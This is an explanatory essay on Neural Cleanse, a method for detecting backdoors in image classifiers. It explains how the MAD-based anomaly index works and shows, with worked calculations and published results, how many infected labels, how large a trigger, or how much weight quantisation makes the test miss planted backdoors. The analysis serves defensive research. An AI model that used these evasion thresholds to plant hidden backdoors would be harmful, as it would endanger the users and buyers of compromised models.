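# How many infected labels and enlarged triggers defeat the median-absolute-deviation test for backdoors in image classifiers

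## How Neural Cleanse turns trigger sizes into a verdict

A backdoor in an image classifier is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise performs about as well as a clean one, so a buyer who checks its accuracy on ordinary test images sees nothing wrong. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign model on data that included images of stop signs with a yellow square pasted on, labelled as speed limits. The model classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed limits, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean model. They then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

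That attack affected one kind of sign. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) takes a wider version as its standard case, in which the same sticker makes the classifier label stop, yield and do-not-enter signs as speed limits. "Speed limit" is then an infected label, an output class that some trigger makes the classifier assign to inputs.

Neural Cleanse tests whether a model has an infected label and tries to identify it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits it as the first defence to work by reconstructing the trigger. For every label, the defender computes the smallest pattern that would make the model assign images to that label, then looks for any pattern that is suspiciously small compared with the rest.

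The defender has downloaded a trained model or paid someone else to train one. They have the model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run an optimisation, but none of the attacker's poisoned images. They do not need the original training set. Wang and colleagues used clean training images in their main experiments, then repeated the detection with half of the test images and reached the same verdict on every model.

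### A smallest trigger for every label

The search begins by picking one label, $y_t$, and supposing that it is an attacker's target. A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image with the same dimensions as the inputs, and it supplies the colours. The mask $m$ is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and it sets how much of the pattern shows through. Applying the trigger to a clean image $x$ gives a blended image $x'$:

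$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ the colour channel. The pattern replaces the pixel completely where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. A real sticker needs only those two values, but the defender also allows values in between so that gradient descent can adjust the mask in small steps.

Writing $A(x,m,\Delta)$ for the blended image, the defender solves

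$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $f$ is the model's prediction and $X$ the set of clean images. The first term, $\ell$, is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives $y_t$ a high probability. The second is a penalty on size. $|m|$ is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of its entries, and this is the trigger norm on which everything later depends. Sixteen fully replaced pixels give a norm of 16, and so do thirty-two half-replaced ones. Without the penalty the optimiser could simply paint a picture of the target class over the whole image.

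The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the run so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to $y_t$. Every label therefore ends up with a working trigger, whether or not anybody planted one, so the defender can learn almost nothing from success rates and has to compare the triggers' sizes. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) confirms the high success rates on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered there succeeded more than 99% of the time on clean models and under each of four attacks.

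The defender then repeats the search for every label and collects the norms. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, this took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 14.6 seconds per label. Wang and colleagues also tried a faster version, which stops the search early and finishes it only for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers so far and for 100 random labels, which provide a sample of ordinary norms. This version took 1.3 hours and changed the model's final score only from 3.91 to 3.92.

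### Why a planted trigger caps the recovered one

Suppose an attacker has trained a white square of four by four pixels into a traffic-sign model, so that any sign bearing it comes out as a speed limit. That square is itself one of the candidates in the defender's search: a mask with sixteen ones and zeros elsewhere. The smallest trigger that works cannot be larger than a trigger that works, so the minimum for "speed limit" is at most 16. Wang and colleagues write the argument as

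$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ is the smallest change that sends every input to label $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the planted trigger.

The left half of this line follows from the definition of a minimum. The right half is an assumption that reaching any clean label takes a much larger change than the attacker's trigger. This is reasonable for a small sticker, since making a clean model classify every kind of sign as a yield sign should require changing a fair part of the image. But no theorem guarantees it, and whether it holds depends on how distinct the classes are and what size of trigger the attacker chose.

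Nothing stops the recovered trigger from being far smaller than the planted one. The norms from the 2019 experiments vary a good deal in this respect:

| Model | Labels | Planted trigger norm | Recovered trigger norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 |
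| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the first four models, which carry BadNets-style backdoors, the recovered trigger sat in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it. The last two models come from a different attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. For these, the optimiser found other patterns that exploit the same backdoor, about one-eleventh and one-sixth the size of the original triggers and in different parts of the image. Their small size helps detection, but they are a poor guide to what the attacker's trigger looked like.

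In practice, the recovered trigger can also slightly exceed the cap. Gradient descent finds a good solution but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one. The cap also assumes that the planted trigger works on all inputs, whereas the square in the traffic-sign model worked on 97.4% of them. Because the defender's search requires a success rate above 99%, the recovered trigger may need to be a little larger than the planted one.

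### From norms to an anomaly index

In the third step, Neural Cleanse sets how small a trigger must be to count as suspicious. It uses medians rather than the mean and standard deviation, because an extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, which makes that value harder to detect. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the values from their own median.

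Suppose a made-up model has seven labels, with trigger norms of 12, 58, 61, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median norm is 64. The sorted distances from it are 0, 2, 3, 6, 6, 11 and 52, and their median, the MAD, is 6. Replacing the 12 with 1 would change neither the median norm nor the MAD. The mean of the original norms is 58 and their standard deviation is about 21, so the label with norm 12 is only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean.

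To make the MAD comparable with a standard deviation, one multiplies it by 1.4826. Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD of normal data equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1.4826 is 1 divided by 0.6745. The anomaly index of a label with trigger norm $n_i$ is its distance from the median in these units:

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|\,n_i - \operatorname{median}(n)\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

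In the made-up example, the scaled MAD is 8.9, and the label with a trigger norm of 12 has an anomaly index of 5.8. Neural Cleanse marks a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

The second condition matters because the index measures distance from the median in both directions. An unusually large norm means that images are hard to push into that label. A planted trigger can only make a label easier to reach, so a high index caused by a large norm is not evidence of a backdoor.

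Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The normal distribution supports only the weaker claim that fewer than 5% of ordinary values fall that far from the centre in either direction. That rate applies to each label, so false alarms become more likely as the number of labels grows. Trigger norms are not normally distributed, since they cannot be negative and their distribution is lopsided. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and cite later statistical work showing that the MAD works for asymmetric data too, but the factor 1.4826 loses its exact meaning. The MAD is also a noisy estimate when there are few values, and a digit classifier supplies only ten norms. The manual of the statistics package SAS lists low efficiency on normal data as the MAD's drawback.

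### The released traffic-sign model

The authors published their code together with an infected traffic-sign model, and the output for it shows the arithmetic on real numbers. The 43 trigger norms have a median of 64.47. The script prints a MAD of 13.24 and flags label 33, whose recovered trigger has a norm of 16.12:

$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65$$

The printed "MAD" already includes the factor 1.4826, and the raw median distance is about 8.93. Applying the factor again would give an anomaly index of 2.46, and the same mistake could reverse the verdict for an index closer to the threshold.

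The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a typical label in this model needs a trigger equivalent to about 6% of the image, while label 33 needs 1.6%. The cut-off of 2 corresponds to a norm of 64.47 − 2 × 13.24 = 37.99. An infected label could therefore have a recovered trigger more than twice as large as label 33's and still be flagged, if the other labels' norms stayed the same. Norms cannot be negative, so the highest index a small trigger could get is 64.47 / 13.24 = 4.87, for a label that needed no trigger.

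### What the 2019 validation covered

Wang and colleagues tested the index on the six infected models in the table above and on their clean counterparts. All the infected models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. In each infected model, the infected label had the smallest norm, far below the median, but the test also flagged 23 clean labels in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square.

The index clearly separated infected models from clean ones, but only on a narrow set of cases. Each infected model had exactly one infected label. In the four models infected for the paper, the trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The two Trojan models share one clean original, so the comparison includes five distinct clean networks, not six. The experiment shows that the index works when one label is infected and the right half of the inequality holds by a wide margin.

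In a later test under similar conditions, Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, trained classifiers on GTSRB and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one infected label and a white square of three by three pixels as the trigger. Using the same cut-off of 2, Neural Cleanse also detected both of these backdoors, while the four other defences in the comparison detected neither. On CIFAR-10 the infected label had a norm of 215.6, which is 24% below the median of 282.1, whereas label 33 in the released traffic-sign model is 75% below its median. For a 24% gap to give an index above 2, the scaled MAD must have been under 33.3, so the detection depended on the clean labels having similar norms.

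The same figures show that the search can stop far from the minimum. The planted square covers nine pixels. Pandey and Ye weight their norm by the pattern's colour values, so 215.6 is not a pixel count, but the weighting alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. They ran 1,000 steps per label with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01, and the optimiser probably never got near the smallest trigger. They then compressed the CIFAR-10 model's weights to eight-bit integers, a common step before deployment. The backdoor still worked on 99.8% of triggered images, but the search now returned a norm of 27.9 for every label, so the MAD was zero and no label could stand out.

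The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, found that the wider family of methods that reconstruct triggers performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds.

### Two assumptions about the attacker

Wang and colleagues state the two assumptions on which the comparison rests. They "assume the majority of labels remain uninfected" because attackers value stealth and are unlikely to risk discovery by putting many backdoors into one model. They also write that the trigger "should be reasonably small to avoid detection". Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, likewise list a small local trigger among the method's working assumptions. They add that trigger reconstruction assumes a trigger that works on inputs from any class,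 which *Neural Cleanse* includes in its definition of a backdoor.

Both reasons concern an attacker who wants to escape the notice of a person who looks at the images or checks the model's accuracy. An attacker who expects Neural Cleanse has to evade a test that flags one small value among many large ones, and a bigger trigger or more infected labels may do that better. Infected labels can also shift the median and the MAD well before they outnumber the clean ones, so the majority condition is weaker than it sounds.

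## What infected labels do to the median and the spread

Wang and colleagues chose the MAD because it is "known to be resilient in the presence of multiple outliers". Statisticians measure this resilience by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that someone would have to replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is about one half for both the median and the MAD. Neural Cleanse can still miss backdoors in fewer than half of the labels, because an estimate can move far enough to hide every infected label while staying within bounds.

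### What a breakdown point of one half guarantees

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the breakdown point to a 1968 dissertation by Frank Hampel, and its simpler version for finite samples to work by Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, gives a short proof for the median that applies directly to trigger norms. In a model with 43 labels, the median is the 22nd smallest norm. If an attacker infects 21 labels, 22 clean ones remain, and the median is still a clean norm however small the infected norms are. If the attacker infects one more label, the median becomes an infected norm.

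With 21 infected labels, the median is therefore guaranteed only to be no lower than the smallest remaining clean norm, which is far below the clean model's median.

A measure of spread such as the MAD can break down in two ways, which Rousseeuw calls explosion, where the estimate grows without limit, and implosion, where it shrinks to zero. Its breakdown point is the smallest share of replaced values that makes either possible. Trigger norms lie between zero and the number of pixels in the image, so they can't grow without limit. The anomaly index can still fail, because infected labels can reduce it by pulling the median down towards their own norms, widening the MAD, or both.

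Statisticians call it masking when outliers distort an estimate so much that they escape detection. The median protects well against masking when there is only one outlier. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives five measurements of a length, one with a misplaced decimal point. That value is ten times larger than the others. It lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, but 1,277.5 scaled MADs from the median. When an attacker infects several labels, the trigger norms contain several outliers, and these are less extreme than the one in the example.

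A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee that a method detects outliers well. In *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993), Davies and Gather showed that two families of detection methods both reach the highest possible breakdown point but differ in their worst-case performance.

### A model with ten labels

Suppose a clean classifier has ten labels with trigger norms of 50, 55, 60, 63, 66, 70, 74, 78, 85 and 90. These numbers are invented, but their spread is plausible. The median is 68 and the MAD is 9, or 13.3 after scaling. An attacker then infects the labels with the smallest norms, one at a time, and each infected label's norm drops to 12.

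| Infected labels | Median | Scaled MAD | Index of an infected label | Cut-off norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 13.3 | 4.20 | 41.3 |
| 2 | 68 | 13.3 | 4.20 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 68 | 20.0 | 2.80 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 68 | 28.9 | 1.94 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 41 | 43.0 | 0.67 | below zero |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The test detects up to three infected labels but misses all four when four of the ten labels are infected. The assumption that most labels are uninfected still holds in that case, since six are clean.

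The first four infections change the MAD but not the median, because the infected labels' norms were already below the median. In the clean model, the ten distances from the median are 2, 2, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13, 17, 18 and 22, and the MAD is 9, the average of the middle two. The first two infections turn the distances 18 and 13 into 56, and the middle pair stays at 8 and 10. The third turns the 8 into 56, and the middle pair becomes 10 and 17. The fourth turns the 10 into 56, and the middle pair becomes 17 and 22. By then the MAD has more than doubled, to 19.5, although no clean label's norm has changed.

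With five infected labels, the median is 41, halfway between the infected norm of 12 and the smallest clean norm, 70. The five infected norms and the smallest clean norm are all 29 from the median, so the MAD is 29 and the index of an infected label is 1 divided by 1.4826, or 0.67. The index is the same whatever the norms are, as long as exactly half of the labels share one small norm, so a smaller trigger would not raise it.

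The result depends little on which labels the attacker picks. If the infected labels replace the largest norms instead of the smallest, the median does move, but the test still fails at the fourth infected label. The index is 3.73, 3.34, 2.92 and 1.76 for one to four infected labels.

Real infected labels would not all have the same norm, which matters more. Suppose the four infected norms are 6, 10, 14 and 18. The cut-off is still 10.2, so the test flags the first two and misses the others. Neural Cleanse would correctly report that the model has a backdoor, but a defender who repaired only the flagged labels would leave two backdoors in place.

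### The general case

The same calculation works for any number of labels if one assumes a distribution for the clean norms. Let them be normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let a fraction $e$ of all labels be infected, with norms well below the clean ones. Half of all norms must lie below the median. The infected labels supply $e$ of that half, so only $0.5 - e$ has to come from the clean labels, which make up $1 - e$ of the total. If the median lies $z$ standard deviations from the clean mean, then

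$$\Phi(z) = \frac{0.5 - e}{1 - e}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. With no infected labels the right side is one half and $z$ is zero. With 20% infected it is 0.375, so the median sits at the 37.5th percentile of the clean norms.

The MAD is the half-width of the interval around the median that holds half of all labels. The infected labels lie outside this interval, so the clean labels must fill it alone, and it has to hold a larger share of them. Writing $s$ for the half-width in clean standard deviations,

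$$\Phi(z+s) - \Phi(z-s) = \frac{0.5}{1 - e}$$

Neural Cleanse flags a norm more than two scaled MADs below the median. To be flagged, an infected norm must therefore lie more than $-z + 2 \times 1.4826\,s$ clean standard deviations below the clean mean.

The table below gives the solutions, which are an original calculation, not experimental results. The last column converts the required distance into a norm for the released traffic-sign model. It uses that model's median of 64.47 as the clean mean and its scaled MAD of 13.24 as the clean standard deviation, because a single infected label among 43 barely changes either.

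| Share of labels infected | Median, below the clean mean | Scaled MAD | Required distance below the clean mean | Cut-off norm, traffic-sign model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 38.0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 2.4 | 32.3 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.38 | 3.1 | 23.6 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 1.57 | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.84 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 2.88 | 6.7 | below zero |

(The middle three columns are in clean standard deviations.)

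The required distance rises slowly at first, then steeply, and grows without limit as the infected share approaches one half, the breakdown point. Most of the increase comes from the spread. When 40% of labels are infected, the lower median accounts for about one of the 6.7 standard deviations and the wider MAD accounts for the rest.

The figures for the median agree with Rousseeuw's formula for the largest shift that a share $e$ of outliers can cause, $\Phi^{-1}(1/(2-2e))$. Putting every infected norm on the same side, as a backdoor naturally does, is therefore the worst case for the median. Rousseeuw adds that no other estimate of the centre has a smaller worst-case shift, provided that adding a constant to every value moves the estimate by the same constant. Replacing the median with a trimmed mean, for example, would not reduce the worst-case shift.

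There is more room to improve the spread. In *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (1993), Rousseeuw and Croux proposed the $Q_n$ estimator, which takes roughly the first quartile of the distances between all pairs of values and needs no median. Its breakdown point is also one half. Rousseeuw puts its efficiency on normal data at 82%, compared with 37% for the MAD, so the MAD needs more than twice as many values to be equally precise. But $Q_n$ can still collapse to zero. In the ten-label example, it is proportional to the fifteenth smallest of the 45 distances between pairs. Six labels with the same norm produce fifteen distances of zero, so $Q_n$ reaches zero at the same point as the MAD.

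Extrapolating from the effect of a single outlier underestimates the damage when many labels are infected. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, developed a measure of that effect, essentially the first derivative of an estimate with respect to a small amount of contamination. For the scaled MAD on normal data, the largest value of this derivative is 1.167. With 10% of labels infected, a straight-line extrapolation gives a scaled MAD of 1.12 standard deviations, close to the correct 1.14. At 40% it gives 1.47, about half the true value of 2.88. Tests with one or two infected labels will therefore make Neural Cleanse look more robust against many infected labels than it is.

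### The index has a ceiling

In the statistical examples an outlier can always lie farther out. Trigger norms stop at zero, so the index of a small trigger can't exceed

$$\frac{\operatorname{median}(n)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

or 4.87 in the traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues released. If the scaled MAD exceeds half the median, the ceiling is below 2 and Neural Cleanse can't flag any label at all. This can happen in a clean model whose classes differ a great deal in how hard they are to reach, and infected labels push any model towards it.

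If the attacker had infected more of the traffic-sign model's 43 labels, each with the same norm of 16.1 as label 33, the table above implies that the test would have flagged them with up to 11 labels infected and missed them from 12 on. With a quarter of the labels infected, the cut-off is 17.2, just above their norm. With about a third infected, a label must lie 4.9 standard deviations below the clean mean to be flagged, which is the whole distance from that mean to zero. From 15 infected labels on, Neural Cleanse would miss even a label that needed no trigger.

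These counts are approximate. By the large-sample formula, a scaled MAD computed from 43 normal values is typically off by about 18%, and one from ten values by about 37%, so the limit in a particular model could easily be a few labels higher or lower. Clean norms also tend to be skewed, and a long tail of large norms would probably make the test fail with fewer infected labels. Once the median has moved down, few clean labels remain below it, and the MAD interval must extend into the tail to include enough of them. Planting a dozen backdoors may also change the clean labels' norms, which the calculation holds fixed. Experiments with many infected labels can measure the limit directly and check the estimate of a quarter.

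### When most labels are infected

When more than half the labels are infected, the median falls among the infected norms, so those norms count as ordinary. Suppose six labels in the ten-label model are infected, with norms of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, which vary so that the MAD isn't zero. The four clean norms are 74, 78, 85 and 90. The median is now 14.5 and the scaled MAD is 5.9. The smallest infected norm has an index of 0.76, while the clean labels have indices between 10 and 13.

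The four clean labels are strong outliers here, but their norms are unusually large, and Neural Cleanse flags only unusually small ones. It therefore reports the model as clean. If a defender dropped that rule, the test would detect the anomaly but identify the four clean labels as infected. Rousseeuw and Hubert use the term "swamping" for cases like this, where good values look like outliers.

An estimate based only on the norms of one model can't avoid this. Rousseeuw's intuition is that if more than half of the values are outliers, there is no way to distinguish them from the regular ones. Davies and Gather trace the limit to the requirement that the estimate must shift whenever all the data shift. They point out that knowing in advance the range in which the true centre must lie can give an estimate with a breakdown point of one. A backdoor test would need outside information for this,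 such as the norms that clean models of the same kind usually have. A median of 14.5 would look wrong to a defender who knew that ordinary traffic-sign labels need norms around 64.

### When the norms are almost equal

The index can also flag a clean label when the norms are close together. Suppose ten clean labels have norms of 97, 99.2, 99.5, 99.7, 99.9, 100.1, 100.3, 100.5, 100.8 and 101. The median is 100 and the scaled MAD is 0.74, so the label with a norm of 97 has an index of 4.05. Its norm is only 3% below the median, a difference that could easily come from the optimiser stopping a little early. In the earlier example, one infected label with a trigger less than a fifth of the usual size had a similar index of 4.20.

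The index measures how unusual a norm is relative to the others, regardless of how much smaller it is in absolute terms. If the spread is tiny, almost any difference is unusual. The extreme case is a MAD of zero, which occurs whenever more than half of the norms are identical. This happened with Pandey and Ye's eight-bit model, where the search returned the same norm for every label. The problem also arises in general work on finding outliers, where *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) needs an explicit assumption to keep the MAD from degenerating to zero.

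Davies and Gather show that ties lower the MAD's breakdown point from one half to one half minus the largest share of values that are equal. If 30% of the norms coincide, changing another 20% can be enough to break it down. They propose a modified MAD that widens the interval around the median. If a share $\Delta$ of the values inside the interval are tied, it must hold $(1+\Delta)/2$ of all values instead of half. In the ten-label example with six infected norms of 12, the interval must hold eight labels, and the modified MAD is 66 instead of zero. This removes the division by zero but doesn't find the backdoors, because the infected labels are still at distance zero from the median.

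In July 2026, Riaño, Picek and colleagues described a cruder repair in *Temporal Poisoning*. They tested Neural Cleanse on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through pulses over time. Their backdoors responded to the timing of events in a recording, but their main version of Neural Cleanse searched only for patterns that stay constant over time. That search couldn't represent the trigger, so the recovered masks often looked alike for every class and the index became unstable. To address this, they kept the deviation in the denominator at or above 5% of the median and clipped the index.

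With this floor, the test flags a label only if its norm is at least 10% below the median, or about 15% below if the factor 1.4826 is applied after the floor. In the example of nearly equal norms, the index of the label with norm 97 drops from 4.05 to 0.6 or less. Pandey and Ye would still have detected the infected label in the uncompressed CIFAR-10 model, because its norm was 24% below the median.

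In the three convolutional networks that Riaño and colleagues tested, the highest index of any class averaged 0.47, 0.02 and 0.09 over three training runs, and the test never flagged the target. These low values correctly reflect norms that hardly differ, but the networks still had backdoors. In a transformer trained on recordings of handwritten digits, however, the test flagged the true target in two of three runs, with indices of 4.40 and 3.36. Because of the floor, a vanishing MAD can't explain those scores. The target's norm must have been at least 22% below the median in one run and 17% in the other. Riaño and colleagues conclude that training had made the target class unusually easy to reach with a small spatial change, even though the search could not have found the timing trigger itself.

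Such a floor can only raise the denominator, so it can suppress a false alarm but can't recover an infected label that masking has hidden. With four infected labels in the ten-label example, a floor of 5% of the median is 3.4, below the scaled MAD of 28.9, so the index stays at 1.94.

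## Separate triggers planted in many labels

The 2019 paper *Neural Cleanse* directly measures how many infected labels defeat the test. Wang and colleagues planted several independent backdoors in one model, each with its own target label and trigger, and used mutually exclusive colour patterns to keep the triggers distinct. They then increased the number of infected labels until the anomaly index no longer identified the model as infected.

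In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult beyond 8 infected labels out of 43. The other three models had limits of their own:

| Model | Labels | Largest number below half | One quarter | Most infected labels detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 21 | 10.8 | 8 (18.6%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 641 | 320.8 | 375 (29.2%) |
| PubFig | 65 | 32 | 16.3 | 24 (36.9%) |

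As a share of labels, every limit is well below the breakdown point of one half, so the test fails while most labels are still clean. The estimate of a quarter is closer to the limits, but it is only a rough guide. It came from the released traffic-sign model, for which the formula predicted detection up to 11 infected labels. The same formula would give a limit of 8 if the clean norms were spread 18% more widely than in that model, and 18% is about the sampling error of a scaled MAD computed from 43 values.

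PubFig fits the estimate less well. When 36.9% of labels are infected, the formula requires an infected norm to lie 5.7 clean standard deviations below the clean mean. Norms cannot be negative, so the standard deviation of the clean norms must have been under 18% of their mean, compared with about 21% in the released traffic-sign model. Perhaps the PubFig classes are about equally hard to reach because they are all faces. The limit depends on how similar the clean norms are, so no single percentage will hold for every model.

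*Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), a dissertation that covers the same experiment, plots the traffic-sign index as an average over ten rounds. Near the limit, some individual models probably scored above 2 and others below. The plot gives one index per model, which elsewhere in the dissertation is the index of the label with the smallest trigger. The limits therefore probably mark the point where the test stops detecting that a model is infected. The test may start to miss individual infected labels before that point.

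### What many backdoors cost the attacker

Wang and colleagues expected a model to have a "maximum capacity" for learning backdoors, beyond which its ordinary performance would suffer. Three of their four models (digit, traffic-sign and PubFig) could learn a trigger for every label without any effect on classification accuracy. An attacker could therefore infect enough traffic-sign labels to escape the test without reducing the model's accuracy.

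In YouTube Face, average attack success fell clearly once triggers infected more than 15.6% of the labels, or about 200. The test kept working up to 375 infected labels, so an attacker who wants to hide in this model has to accept weaker backdoors, at least on average. An attacker who cares about only one target might train that backdoor thoroughly and use the rest as decoys, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The decoys may not work well, because the defender's search requires a success rate above 99%, and a partly learned backdoor might not make the recovered trigger much smaller.

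Later attacks suggest that the ceiling in YouTube Face came more from the training method than from the number of labels. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds a small module to a finished model instead of retraining it. The module infected all labels at once, with 100% attack success and no loss of accuracy. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) targets all 1,000 classes in the ImageNet-1K photograph collection by poisoning 0.15% of the training data, or roughly two images per class. It can use so few because its triggers share features across classes. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) reported an attack on all ImageNet-1K classes with invisible triggers, which reached up to 91.3% success with 0.16% of the data poisoned.

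Some attackers also have a reason to want many targets. *FFCBA* (2025) gives the example of someone who steers a self-driving car along any chosen path by altering roadside signs. Hou, Hua and colleagues (*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, 2022) imagine an intruder who wants to enter several managers' offices in a company with face-recognition locks. Neither case fits the assumption that an attacker will plant few backdoors to stay hidden.

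### The search still finds the triggers

Even when too many labels were infected for the anomaly index to detect them, Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and on inspection the recovered triggers looked similar to the planted ones. In the round whose norms they plotted for the traffic-sign model, every infected label had a smaller norm than every clean label, so sorting by norm would have ranked the infected labels first, even where the anomaly index was too low to flag anything.

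The defender searches for each label's trigger separately, so a backdoor in one label does not stop the defender from finding the trigger for another. Infected labels affect whether the others are flagged only when the defender compares the trigger norms with a shared median and MAD.

Results from a different defence support the view that separate triggers behave like separate backdoors. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used patches of different intensities to target 2, 5, 8 or all 10 classes of CIFAR-10. They tested a defence that finds images whose predicted label stays the same when the defender amplifies some of the model's internal parameters, then trains the model to unlearn them. It reduced attack success to below 40% in all four settings. They conclude that an attack with separate triggers is essentially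 a combination of several all-to-one attacks, and that many defences built for one target still work against it. The Neural Cleanse score is an exception because it depends on the other labels being clean.

### Inspecting or patching every label

Wang and colleagues suggest that, when the score fails, a cautious defender can inspect the recovered triggers by hand or patch every label without first determining which ones are infected.

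Inspection is easiest when the planted trigger is a compact patch, as it was in their experiment. But the trigger recovered for a clean class can look meaningful too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows one for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" that resembles an airplane. A person might correctly dismiss that pattern as a picture of the class, but judging the patterns for 1,283 faces this way would be slow and error-prone. An unfamiliar pattern can also come from a backdoor, since the triggers recovered from the two Trojan models did not resemble the planted ones.

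Patching needs no such judgement. To patch a label, Wang and colleagues take a 10% sample of the original training data and add the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images, keeping the correct labels. They then train the model on this sample for one pass so it learns to ignore the trigger. In the traffic-sign model with one infected label, this cut attack success from 97.40% to 0.14%. The same extra training on clean images alone left it at 95.69%, so the repair depends on the recovered trigger.

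With all 43 traffic-sign labels infected, patching every label reduced average attack success to 2.83%, a strong result for a case in which the anomaly index is useless. However, the average could be this low even if one trigger still worked every time, as long as the other 42 succeeded only about 0.5% of the time on average. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a defender would want to know the highest success rate as well as the average.

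The repair also has costs:

- **Computation.** The defender needs a finished trigger for every label, which Wang and colleagues say can take up to 17 days for more complicated models, such as the Trojan ones. The faster search, which finishes only 200 labels, would leave about 250 of 375 infected YouTube labels without a finished trigger.
- **Accuracy.** Patching the single infected traffic-sign label lowered accuracy from 96.51% to 92.91%. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the model with all 43 labels patched. They did find that patching the 23 clean labels wrongly flagged in YouTube Face cost less than one percentage point, but that is a small share of its labels.
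- **Repetition.** One search finds one trigger per label, and an attacker can plant several. When Wang and colleagues gave one traffic-sign label nine triggers in different positions, the first round of patching removed only one of them. Three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

They also tested a filter that rejects incoming images if they strongly activate the neurons associated with a recovered trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter still caught most triggered images when the model had many backdoors.

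Patching every label doesn't show whether the model was infected. Patching should also disable the triggers recovered from a clean model, and the defender doesn't have the attacker's triggers to measure how well they worked before the repair. The answer matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust the supplier again or recheck decisions the model has already made. Detecting whether a model has a backdoor was also the first goal Wang and colleagues set for Neural Cleanse.

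### Later attacks with several targets

The 2019 experiment varied the number of infected labels while keeping the triggers small and visible. Later studies of attacks with several targets usually also changed the trigger, so their low anomaly indices are harder to interpret.

In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) hid a short binary message in an image's red, green or blue channel. The message in each channel triggered a different target class, so three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were infected labels. In a second version, all three messages together triggered a single target. Neural Cleanse missed both backdoors. The highest anomaly index of any class was 1.65 with three targets and 0.81 with one, compared with 1.32 in a clean model.

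Wang and colleagues could detect at most three infected labels out of ten in the digit model, so a score of 1.65 is not surprising by itself. But if the number of labels were the main problem, the model with one target should have been easier to detect, and it scored lower than the clean model. The faint trigger is a more likely explanation for that low score, although the backdoor may also have been harder to recover because it needed three messages at once.

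Xue and colleagues repeated the test on ten classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With three targets, Neural Cleanse flagged the model, but it identified labels 0, 2 and 7 as the targets when the true ones were 0, 1 and 2. Picking three of the ten labels at random would find at least two of the targets 18% of the time. The recovered triggers for labels 0 and 2 also did not resemble the planted ones. *A4O* (2025) reports an index above 2 for a clean TinyImageNet model, so the flag may be due as much to the dataset as to the backdoors.

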